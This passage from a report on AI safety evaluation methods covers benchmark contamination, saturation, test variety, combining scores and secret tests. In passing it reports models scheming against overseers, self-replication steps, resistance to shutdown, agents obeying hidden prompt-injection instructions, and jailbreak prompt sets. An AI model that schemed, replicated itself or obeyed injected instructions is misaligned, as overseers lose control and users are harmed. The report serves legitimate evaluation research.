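Contamination matters less for tests of factual knowledge than for tests of skills such as fixing software bugs. An attacker could still use a fact that a model has memorised from a test, but a model that has memorised the fix for one bug may be unable to fix a similar one. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's conclusion that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect whether models saw the relevant software projects in training.

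Contamination usually makes a model look more dangerous on a capability test, which may lead to unnecessary precautions, but it makes the model look safer on a safeguard test. If a developer trains a model to refuse the exact requests in a public test, the model may get full marks and still answer those requests when they are reworded. Evaluators therefore have a stronger reason to insist on fresh questions for safeguard tests than for capability tests.

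There is an exception when a developer compares a new model's capability score with an old model's. Suppose the old model had memorised some of the benchmark's answers, and the developer then removed the benchmark from the new model's training data. The new model could be more capable but score lower, and the developer might wrongly conclude that it needs no further testing.

### Precision where the decision lies

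The saturation index measures whether a benchmark can distinguish between the best models, which is useful for choosing a model to buy or compiling a leaderboard. A safety evaluator usually needs to know whether a particular model is capable enough to be dangerous. This requires a test that is precise near that level of ability, even if it can't rank the top five models.

Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model of ability and difficulty in which a question provides p(1 − p) information about an AI model's ability, where p is the chance that the AI model answers correctly. The information is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. When the AI model's ability is three units above the question's difficulty, p is about 95% and the information is 0.045. An evaluator would need between five and six times as many of these easy questions as questions with a p of 50% to estimate ability equally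 precisely.

If the danger threshold lies at a particular level of ability, the best questions are therefore those that a model at that level gets right about half the time. What a result means depends on where the test lies:

| Difficulty of the test | If the model does badly | If the model does very well |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the danger threshold | It is probably below the threshold | It could be on either side |
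| Close to the threshold | It is probably below the threshold | It is probably above the threshold |
| Well above the threshold | It could be on either side | It is almost certainly above the threshold |

The first row describes most older tests. Even if the strongest models score high on them, they can still rule out dangerous capabilities in a weak model, provided testers have drawn out its best performance. For example, a small model that gets 27% on the four-option biology questions in WMDP has barely beaten the 25% expected from guessing.

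The last row covers very difficult new tests, which can make a model look safer than it is. A model that fails every question may still be able to help a beginner with problems that experts consider simple. If a developer replaces an easy test with a research-level one, its model's score could drop from 95% to 5% without the model becoming any safer.

When the available tests are all too easy, a developer may have to rely mainly on staff impressions, which may be right but which outsiders can't reproduce. Anthropic did this when it assessed whether Mythos Preview could automate AI research enough to cross a threshold in its safety framework. It decided that the model could not, mainly because staff who used it every day didn't think it was close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than it had been in the same judgement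 about any earlier model. It also acknowledged that the basis was hard to show to others, because the model did very well on the kinds of task that can serve as formal tests.

An older test can remain useful for a lower threshold after it stops being useful for a higher one. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still uses the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to help assess the lower of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

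Evaluators can also keep just the useful part of an old test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used answers from 192 models to estimate how difficult more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks were, and how sharply each question separated stronger models from weaker ones. With these estimates, the researchers could predict a model's performance from 1% to 3% of the questions. An evaluator could use the same estimates to pick the questions nearest the danger threshold, but someone would first have to establish where that threshold lies, which can't be done from the estimates alone.

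### What older tests have that new ones lack

An older benchmark has a record of past results. If a new model scores 70% on a benchmark that came out last week, nobody can say whether this is a sudden jump or part of a steady rise. If earlier models scored 30%, 42% and 55% on an older benchmark, the evaluator can see how fast ability is growing and plan for the next model.

Developers often break these records by dropping a test once it no longer makes their models look good or shows differences between them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU (general knowledge) or MATH-500 (mathematics). Indian models have their strongest results on these tests, so readers can't directly compare those results with the leading models' scores. The paper also warns that a missing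 score doesn't prove that a test is saturated, because the developer may have left it out to save money or to make its model look better.

A public record of the best scores can also be out of date, which makes a test look harder for current models than it is. An April 2026 copy of TakeoverBench's *Benchmarks* page listed 55% as the best score on Cybench, with no update for six months. Anthropic reported 100% that same month. The best results listed for RepliBench, which tests self-replication skills, and ChemBench, which tests chemistry, were 13 months old, and both belonged to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An evaluator who relied on the page would have seen plenty of room for higher scores, but newer models may already have achieved them. Running a current model on the test is the only sure way to find out.

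People have also had more time to find an older test's faults. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked in MMLU, which had come out four years earlier. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, and these were older on average than the other 20 (51.5 months compared with 30.9). Older tests may be worse, or researchers may just have examined them for longer. A new benchmark with no known errors may therefore have many that nobody has noticed.

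New tests can have less obvious weaknesses too. Anthropic built one from 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox web browser and asked models to turn them into working attacks. Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes the model started from. The test was much narrower than it appeared, so Anthropic added a second version without those bugs.

Some older benchmarks also have the advantage of human scores, which many new ones lack because recruiting experts takes time. Wide use is another advantage. According to its *Biological weapons development* page, TakeoverBench chose the VCT because the major AI companies share it through the Frontier Model Forum, which brings it closer to a common standard than the alternatives.

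### How to connect an old test to a new one

Evaluators who replace an old test can no longer compare new models' scores with past results, but using only the old test leaves little room for scores to rise as models improve. They can address both problems by running both tests on the same models for a while. If the tests measure the same skill, the results show how scores on one correspond to scores on the other.

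Suppose a model gets 80% on the old test and 30% on the new one. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the old test and 3 to 7 on the new one, so they are about 9.3 times as high on the old test. If a later model takes only the new test and gets 60%, its odds there are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 9.3 gives estimated odds of 14 to 1 on the old test, or a score of about 93%. The evaluator can add this score to the old record, clearly marked as an estimate.

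One model isn't enough to establish the connection between the two tests. If a second model's odds are only three times as high on the old test as on the new one, the tests probably measure different things, or one of them has leaked. The models' scores also need to be far from both ends of the scale. On a 100-question test, going from 96 to 98 correct answers roughly doubles the odds, from 24 to 1 to 49 to 1, and so roughly doubles the estimated odds on the other test. Evaluators should therefore start running the new test before the old one saturates. Another reason to start early is that developers withdraw old models, and nobody can then run the new test on them.

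*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends this idea to many benchmarks by fitting one statistical model to all the results. It avoids AI models heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as those with special agent setups for SWE-bench Verified. These rarely have results on other benchmarks, and including them would overstate a model's general ability.

Refusals can make it harder to compare scores across generations of models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that combines several biology tests into one score and follows it across generations. Some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because their developers added safeguards that make them refuse risky biology tasks. The overall trend is still upwards, but an evaluator comparing just two models could mistake a new safeguard for a loss of knowledge.

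### When to retire a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues propose seven reasons for retiring a benchmark. They distinguish full retirement from partial retirement, in which the makers fix or remove the faulty part and release a new version.

| Reason | What it means | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores near the ceiling reveal little about further progress | No general rule |
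| Contamination | Models have memorised questions | Often partial: remove the leaked questions |
| Statistical bias | A model can score well by exploiting an unbalanced set of answers | Often partial: rebalance the questions |
| Annotation errors | Many questions have wrong answers or labels | Partial or full, depending on how many |
| Obsolete task | The task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it | Usually full |
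| Invalid assumptions | The test relies on a simplification that no longer holds | Usually full |
| Changed meanings | Words or social conventions have shifted since people wrote the questions | No general rule |

The paper deliberately sets no numerical thresholds and describes its list as flexible guidance to be refined with experience. It does specify that a retirement notice should include the reason and evidence, the affected version, a timetable, an alternative test, and advice on interpreting past results. Government bodies could retire a benchmark themselves if its makers have disappeared or refuse to do so, but the makers should be able to appeal. In one hypothetical case, a safety institute retires a chemical synthesis test, and the makers appeal, add new compounds and release a better version.

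The replacement may also need replacing. The paper, published in July 2025, includes a sample notice retiring part of the original SWE-bench and directing users to SWE-bench Verified. Seven months later, OpenAI published its damaging audit of SWE-bench Verified.

A less abrupt method is to reduce a benchmark's influence gradually. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper about models for finance, gives each benchmark a weight equal to

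discrimination × coverage × recency

Here discrimination is how well the test separates models, coverage is how many models have taken it, and recency is how new those models are. A test with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of only 0.054, even though it separates models very well. When the best models' scores converge, the weight automatically approaches zero. That is convenient for ranking, but it would be a mistake for safety because it would discard an easy test that can still clear weak models. It could also change a model's overall score from month to month when the model hasn't changed.

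San Joaquin and colleagues recommend separate retirement lists for different uses, which suits dangerous-capability tests better. An evaluator could retire Cybench for comparing the best models and keep it for screening small ones. Fixed lists of benchmarks in laws and company policies are harder to adjust, and Akhtar and Reuel warn that regulators often can't update them as fast as benchmarks become outdated.

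San Joaquin and colleagues also observe that developers have little reason to retire tests that make their models look good. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the incentive can be the opposite, because a high score is unwelcome and a developer may be glad to call the test uninformative. The developer may well be right about the test. But a model that saturates a sound test of hacking has the skills that the test measures, and retiring the test does not change that.

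## How varied should the tests within one risk domain be?

An evaluator may learn little more from six good tests than from one if they all measure the same thing in the same way. Tests within a risk domain can cover different steps of the threat model, such as planning an attack and doing the laboratory work. They can require different skills, such as recalling facts, working out why an experiment failed, or keeping a long task on track. They can also use different formats, such as multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, and tasks in which an agent uses tools. Different people can write the questions, and different people or programs can mark the answers.

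Testing different steps and skills reduces the chance that the evaluator misses a dangerous ability, and using different formats and sources reduces the chance that one fault distorts every score. Both kinds of variety matter because six quizzes by six authors would still leave laboratory work untested, while one team could write a test for every step and mark them all with the same faulty grader.

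### How one test can mislead

A model can be strong at one step of a dangerous task and weak at the next. When AISI ran RepliBench, its set of self-replication tasks, in the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep access to them. If AISI had tested only the early steps, self-replication would have looked close, and testing only the later steps would have hidden the progress.

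The same thing happened within a single biology task. AISI asked agents to design plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The agents could find the right DNA sequences in online databases, even without being told which ones to look for, but they had trouble designing a whole plasmid. For example, they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

The format of the questions also matters. On AISI's written questions about failed experiments, a model first beat human experts in mid-2024, but on questions that included photographs, such as a picture of a contaminated dish, no model did so until mid-2025. A novice who can't describe a problem in words might well send a photograph, so for about a year the written test would have overstated the help available to that person.

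*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark from 22 research groups, uses three formats. The best models reached 90% on multiple-choice questions, 80% on problems with experimental images, and a similarity score of 0.72 on summaries of research literature. These figures don't show which format was hardest, because a similarity score isn't a percentage of correct answers and there were only ten image problems. Eight right answers out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%.

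A fault in a grader can affect every answer it marks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* lists known biases of AI judges, which include inflating the scores of long-winded answers by about 15% and, to a lesser extent, favoring their own writing. If one such judge marks six tests, a wordy model could score too high on all six, and the agreement between them would look like confirmation. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a grader for laboratory instructions in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. Until someone does that study, it would be unwise to rely on one grader of this kind for a whole benchmark set.

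Tests can also share a weakness if their prompts are worded similarly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends using several kinds of prompt for each task, because small changes in wording can change scores a lot. It also recommends consulting experts with a range of views when scientists disagree about a risk.

### What six similar tests are worth

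Suppose each of k tests gives a model's true ability plus some error. The errors are equally large, and those of any two tests have a correlation of ρ. If σ² is the variance of one test's error, the variance of the average error is

(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With independent errors it would be σ² / k. The k tests are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

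| Number of tests | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.17 | 1.23 |

However many tests are run at a ρ of 0.8, together they are equivalent to at most 1.25 independent tests, which is less than two tests provide at a ρ of 0.2.

The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the tests' errors. It is easy to use the correlation between scores by mistake, because that is the figure researchers usually publish. Scores on two biology tests may correlate simply because some models know more biology. If real differences in skill account for 90% of the variation in scores, and error for the other 10%, the scores will correlate at 0.9 even when the errors are independent. An evaluator who put 0.9 into the formula would count six such tests as worth 1.09 tests, when they were worth six.

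The evaluator can't learn about the errors from the scores alone. Experts could mark a sample of answers from both tests, which would show whether the usual graders favour the same models. A cheaper check is to have a second grader mark the same answers. If the ranking of the models changes, the original ranking depended partly on the first grader.

### Labels are a poor guide to variety

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. They checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in the same order. Safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since tests of reasoning often agreed with tests of knowledge as closely as with one another.

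Tests that shared a format sometimes ranked models more similarly than tests that shared a subject. The accuracy score on BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. An evaluator who chose a reasoning test and a knowledge test for variety, based on their labels, could therefore get much the same ranking twice. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between tests doesn't prove one is bad, because two test makers can reasonably mean different things by the same word. Their study left out tests that need more than one exchange with the model, so it doesn't cover hacking exercises or other agent tasks.

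*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* looked for common patterns in the scores of 134 models with complete results on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models, and three together explained 77%. The researchers named each of the three after the tests that depended on it most.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Marked by | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
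| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge trained for the task | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
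| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-scoring model | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |

Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet they fell into three groups. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so running both adds little to a ranking of models, but Do-Not-Answer ranks models differently.

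The groups also differ in how they are graded, with AI judges used for all four tests in the first group and phrase matching for both tests in the last. Some of the apparent difference between abilities may therefore come from the grading. Regrading all the saved answers with one grader would help to settle this.

### Where tests of AI agents disagreed

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found a larger disagreement. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that a user requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks rules to meet a performance target. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are less safe.

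| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the 12 models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. The researchers measured overall agreement among the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.10, no higher than chance would produce.

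This result is less alarming than it sounds because the four benchmarks cover three different dangers. There is no reason to expect that a model that refuses to help a fraudster will also ignore instructions hidden in an email. Ten of the 12 models also scored zero on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them.

The disagreement between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is harder to explain, since both test whether models follow hidden instructions. Attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. The researchers attribute the AgentDojo result to a real weakness, partly because models behaved consistently across its settings. But a mistake in the test setup could produce the same consistency, so an evaluator should read some transcripts before accepting either result.

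AgentDojo places agents in a bank, a travel service, an office and a messaging service, and the models ranked in much the same order in all four settings (correlations of 0.76 to 0.92). For ranking models, a fifth setting of the same kind would probably add less than a different attack.

The paper's survey of 40 benchmarks found that they use very similar methods. Thirty-four run in a sandbox, an isolated and usually simplified environment, and only one uses live websites or services. Twenty-eight use fixed rules for scoring, and 26 give the agent a limited set of tools. Twenty-four measure only safety, so an agent that does nothing useful could get full marks.

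To test for loss of control, an evaluator could choose all six of the survey's benchmarks on autonomy, which cover self-replication, sabotage, resistance to shutdown and other behaviour. But all six run in sandboxes, so if models behave differently when an environment looks artificial, all six scores could be wrong in the same direction. Small details of the environment can matter a great deal, since removing a single tool in one of these tests reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers, from 59% to 3%.

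The paper argues that more realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour. It cites unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks in one such test, compared with 23.9% in a test where an AI model simulated the tools. The two tests used different tasks and models, so the comparison is weak evidence that realism caused the gap. Running the same tasks in both environments would be a much better test.

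### How far biology tests agree

In biology, the evidence on whether benchmarks rank models in the same order is less direct. The findings that the research institute RAND highlights from Ellison and colleagues' work are about which tasks still separate models.

SecureBio compared one unreleased model's results across different kinds of test, with the biological content filter off. The model came first or close to first on question-and-answer tests and beat every human expert score. It did well on ABC-Bench, a set of biosecurity tasks for agents at a computer, but didn't surpass the leading models. On ABLE, in which agents design proteins with specialised software, it was about level with them. Someone who saw only the question-and-answer results might have thought the model was ahead of its rivals at every kind of biology work.

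Differences between subfields also matter, because tests that cover biology well in general can still miss the one area that a threat model depends on. *BioEVAL* covers 11 areas of bioengineering, and models' scores varied substantially between them.

Outsiders often can't check whether a developer's own tests cover different skills or repeat the same one. Epoch AI finds that developers reveal too little about most of their unpublished biology evaluations for anyone else to know exactly what they measure.

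### Measuring variety

In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues propose two measures for safeguard benchmarks. They start from a list of harmful goals, such as getting instructions for a bomb, and generate many prompts meant to trick a model into helping with each. Coverage is the share of goals for which the benchmark has at least one prompt. Versatility is the share of goals for which at least one prompt works on a model, averaged over the models tested.

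If there are ten goals and a benchmark's 20 prompts cover eight of them, its coverage is 80%. If at least one prompt works on Model A for each of six goals, and on Model B for each of two, versatility is (60% + 20%) / 2 = 40%. Versatility reflects how many goals the successful prompts cover, which a success rate doesn't. If 12 of the 20 prompts worked on a model but all 12 concerned the same two goals, the success rate would be 60% and the versatility only 20%.

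The researchers used 200 goals from HarmBench and tried several ways of choosing prompts:

| Benchmark | Success rate | Coverage | Versatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HarmBench | 18.4% | 100% | 18.4% |
| Prompts that fooled the most development models | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| Best prompts for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% |

Choosing only the most successful prompts left out 45 of the 200 goals. Choosing prompts for each goal in turn lowered the success rate by 8.5 points, but it covered every goal and revealed weaknesses on far more of them. The original HarmBench also covers every goal, but its prompts seldom work.

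An evaluator can measure the coverage of a whole benchmark set by using the steps of a threat model in place of the goals. If a threat model has five steps and the tests cover three, coverage is 60%. Both measures depend on the original list, so a set can have 100% coverage and still miss a danger that nobody listed. Low versatility may mean either that the prompts are weak or that the models are well protected.

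Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, measure variety differently when they select questions about images. They favour a question if it makes the categories more even and if its content is unlike that of any question already chosen. They measure evenness with entropy, which is highest when every category has the same number of questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, five biology tests and one chemistry test have an entropy of 0.65, while three of each have an entropy of 1. Entropy is a quick way to notice a lopsided set, but if biology poses most of the risk, it should probably get most of the tests. Differences in content can also mislead, because two questions about quite different things may require the same skill.

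### What variety costs

A test of a new skill often costs more than another quiz. Suppose an evaluator can afford six similar tests with a ρ of 0.8, which are worth 1.2 independent ones. If less similar tests with a ρ of 0.2 cost three times as much each, the evaluator can afford two, worth 1.67 independent tests, and should choose those. If they cost six times as much, the evaluator can afford only one, and the six similar tests are slightly better. This calculation covers only the precision of a score. If nobody has tested a crucial step, even one expensive test of it is usually worth more than greater precision elsewhere.

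Evaluators can shorten their current tests with the method in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and use the resources this frees to add an agent task or a second grader. But the method favours questions that separate existing models well, so the shortened test may leave out a rare request that only a future model would handle dangerously.

Superficial variety has little value. New names, settings or phrasings may reveal that a model has memorised a question, but they don't test another skill. Changing the format may not keep a test useful for longer either. In a study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found that free-text questions were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones.

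### Combining the scores

A varied set of tests produces several scores. For example, a model might score 90 on planning, 80 on finding materials and 20 on laboratory troubleshooting. An evaluator who wants one result for the domain needs a rule for combining these scores.

| Rule | Result | Threat model it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 63 | The attacker gains a little from each of many skills |
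| Maximum | 90 | Any one of the skills is enough to cause harm |
| Every step, using the lowest score | 20 | The model must complete all the steps by itself |

Averaging scores works well when several tests measure the same skill, because independent errors partly cancel out. It can also track general progress in a domain. But low scores on other tests can hide a high score on the one dangerous skill. Averaging can also hide the behaviour that an evaluator wants to see. A model that refuses everything would score 100 on a test of refusing harmful requests and 0 on a test of answering harmless ones. Its average would be 50, the same as a model that got half of each test right.

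The maximum score is a suitable summary when an attacker lacks only one skill or can choose among several routes. A trained chemist may need help with a single step, and a hacker needs only one way into a network. For safeguards, the worst result matters most, since an attacker will look for the trick that works. On the four agent benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower average than Grok 4.20 (0.30 vs. 0.46) but a higher maximum (1.00 vs. 0.74). The attacks that produced the 1.00 matter to a company whose agent reads email from strangers, while AgentHarm is more relevant to a company worried about malicious users.

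Taking the maximum also tends to overstate a model's ability, because the highest of several scores is often high partly by luck. If a model is equally good at six tests and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 6 points too high on average. The scores must be comparable as well. A 90 on an easy quiz may matter less than a 40 on a test that most experts fail, so it's safer to set a danger threshold for each test and check whether the model has crossed any of them.

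Requiring success at every step suits a model that acts alone, as in self-replication. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of obtaining money, 80% of obtaining computing power, 30% of copying itself and 20% of keeping access. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 4%. If it could try each step five times, with each try independent, that chance would rise to about 56%. The rule is therefore safe only when failure ends the attempt or the evaluator has allowed for retries. The rule is also wrong for a model with a human partner who can do the steps the model can't.

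An evaluator who multiplies the scores for each step and leaves out an untested step is assuming that the model would succeed at it, which is cautious. If the evaluator instead takes the highest score across skills, leaving out an untested skill means treating it as harmless, so the gaps have to be listed next to the score.

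## What is lost when the best test cannot be repeated by others?

The most informative tests of catastrophic risk are often the hardest for others to repeat. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks. A simulated cyberattack needs practice computers and secure containment, and experts must mark open-ended biology answers. By contrast, anyone can download a multiple-choice quiz and score a model the same day.

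The best test can be hard to repeat partly because of the harms it measures. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports NIST's view that automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when tasks are subjective, keep changing or involve people. Helping a novice with a failed experiment involves a person, and an attack on a defended network changes as the defenders respond. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks mostly rely on fixed prompts that are easy to measure.

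Keeping a test secret doesn't make it good. A wrong answer key is worse in a private test than in a public one, because fewer people can notice the error.

### Why evaluators keep tests secret

Many evaluators hide their questions to keep them out of training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. It also cites a finding that leaked questions inflate larger models' scores more.

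Running a private test can expose its questions. An evaluator who tests a closed model through the company's programming interface sends the questions to that company in readable form, and has to rely on contracts and promises not to store them. Suppose an evaluator tests models from 15 companies, and each company has an independent 5% chance of letting the questions into its training data. The chance that at least one company does is 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵), and its next model would have an unfair advantage on the test.

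Keeping the questions private also means fewer people can find mistakes in them. If each expert who reads a faulty question has a 20% chance of noticing the fault, a group of ten will catch it 89% of the time, but a group of two will catch it only 36% of the time. Audits of public coding and mathematics tests have found many errors, but outsiders can't audit a private test without its owner's permission.

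Other questions are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that some details of a test could help people misuse AI systems. For example, a full explanation of why a virus experiment failed might help an attacker. Evaluators can publish an ordinary test once they retire it, but not one whose answers would still be dangerous. If institutes can't share these questions with each other, each has to write its own. If one institute tests Model A and another tests Model B on different questions, nobody can tell from the two scores which model is more capable.

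A developer may also not want rivals to learn how it prompts its model, and a government may not want to reveal what it knows about attackers. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person familiar with past dealings with AI companies said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. A reader who doesn't know how a developer prompted its model can't check the claim that the model failed a test because it lacked the ability.

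Governments can keep a test's rules secret as well as its questions. In August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing of advanced models. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion piece, accepts that some details should stay classified but argues that the government could safely publish the criteria and say which models the framework covers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Without the criteria, the public can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test.

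### What counts as repeating a result

People use the word "reproducible" for several kinds of repetition, which reveal different faults.

| What someone does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the run with the same team and setup | How much the score varies by chance | Mistakes in the setup |
| Reruns the same test elsewhere | Mistakes in the setup, or a score that depends on small details of it | Unsuitable questions |
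| Tries to reach the same conclusion with a different test | Whether the conclusion depends on the original questions | Which test is at fault if they disagree |

Two scores for the same model should agree more closely when they come from the same questions. Suppose a model averages 50% on 200 questions, and its chance of success varies between questions with a standard deviation of 40 points. Two runs on the same questions should differ by less than about 6 points 95% of the time. With two separate sets of 200 similar questions, the limit is about 10 points. An 8-point gap therefore suggests that the setups differed if the questions were the same, but could easily be chance if they were not.

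A faithful rerun can confirm a misleading result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how OpenAI used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in which models picked a single correct answer. Its o3 and o1 models both scored 59%. SecureBio later required models to identify every correct answer, which is much harder, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Another team that copied OpenAI's setup would probably have found no difference again. (OpenAI published its report before SecureBio recommended the harder format.)

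Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) uses "confirmation" for checking a developer's own work, which can include rerunning its tests, and "robustness" for applying different methods. Confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, while a model near one might benefit from both. Assessors usually rerun only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They may need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the procedure, from the exact prompts to the marking guide. The Forum acknowledges that this is often difficult.

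### The case for public tests and the case for held-out tests

Monitors that compare many developers have good reasons to prefer public tests. They can run these tests without negotiating with anyone, developers can check their own scores and dispute them, and researchers can correct faulty questions for everyone. Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study* (2025) compared 11 models on 16 benchmarks and released the benchmarks and code, so anyone who doubts the results can rerun the tests. A monitor would also struggle to keep private questions secret, because it would have to send them to every company whose closed models it tests.

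An institute that advises on whether to release a model needs the right answer about that one model, and false reassurance could do serious harm. If the developer has trained the model on a public safeguard test, the institute could advise releasing a model that still gives dangerous help. Held-out questions reduce that risk, but keeping them secret doesn't stop a test from saturating as models improve.

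Government institutes can also use evidence that no public test could include. AISI argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to take national security information into account. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave the center versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Outsiders couldn't rerun those tests even if they had the questions, because they couldn't get the models.

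In October 2026, Scale AI launched DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the Center. Scale's head of policy said at the time that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The argument is sound, though Scale has an interest in it because it makes such tests. The company tested about 30 models and reports that the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. As long as the questions stay private, outsiders can't tell how many of the remaining answers were wrong and how many were correct but marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

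The monitor and the institute can both be right about their own tests. But it is hard for an institute or a developer to convince the public of a result that only it can produce. Evaluators can make such results easier to check in several ways.

### Releasing part of a test

Test makers can publish some questions and keep the rest private, as Scale does with Fortress. If they divide the questions at random, outsiders can use the public part to judge the private part. If outsiders check 100 public questions and find 8 faulty ones, they can estimate that about 8% of the private questions are faulty too, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. They can also compare a model's scores on the two parts, since a much higher score on the public questions suggests contamination. Neither inference works if the makers kept their hardest or most dangerous questions private.

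Another option is to publish the questions but conceal the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a "hash" of each correct answer, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. The same text always produces the same hash, but recovering the text from the hash is impractical. An evaluator hashes the model's answer and checks whether the two hashes match, so anyone can run the test without seeing the correct answers.

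In this simple form, the method works only if the correct answer has one exact wording. It also fails if there are few possible answers, because anyone could hash all four options of a multiple-choice question and see which one matches. The questions are still public, so they must be safe to read.

### Giving the test to a third party

A neutral organisation can hold the questions and run the test for everyone. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched such a programme for blind testing, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models and publishes each score with a measure of uncertainty. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

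Outsiders can't rerun these tests, but they can compare models tested on the same data and scored the same way, without having to rely on developers' own figures. The people who train the models also don't see the questions.

AITE doesn't yet provide evidence about catastrophic risk. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on checking variants in human DNA, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. The programme began with results from a single model. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests but warns that results on the current tasks won't necessarily carry over to new ones. A similar arrangement could work for a virology test, if the custodian had experts to check the questions and enough security to protect them.

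### Testing a model when both sides have secrets

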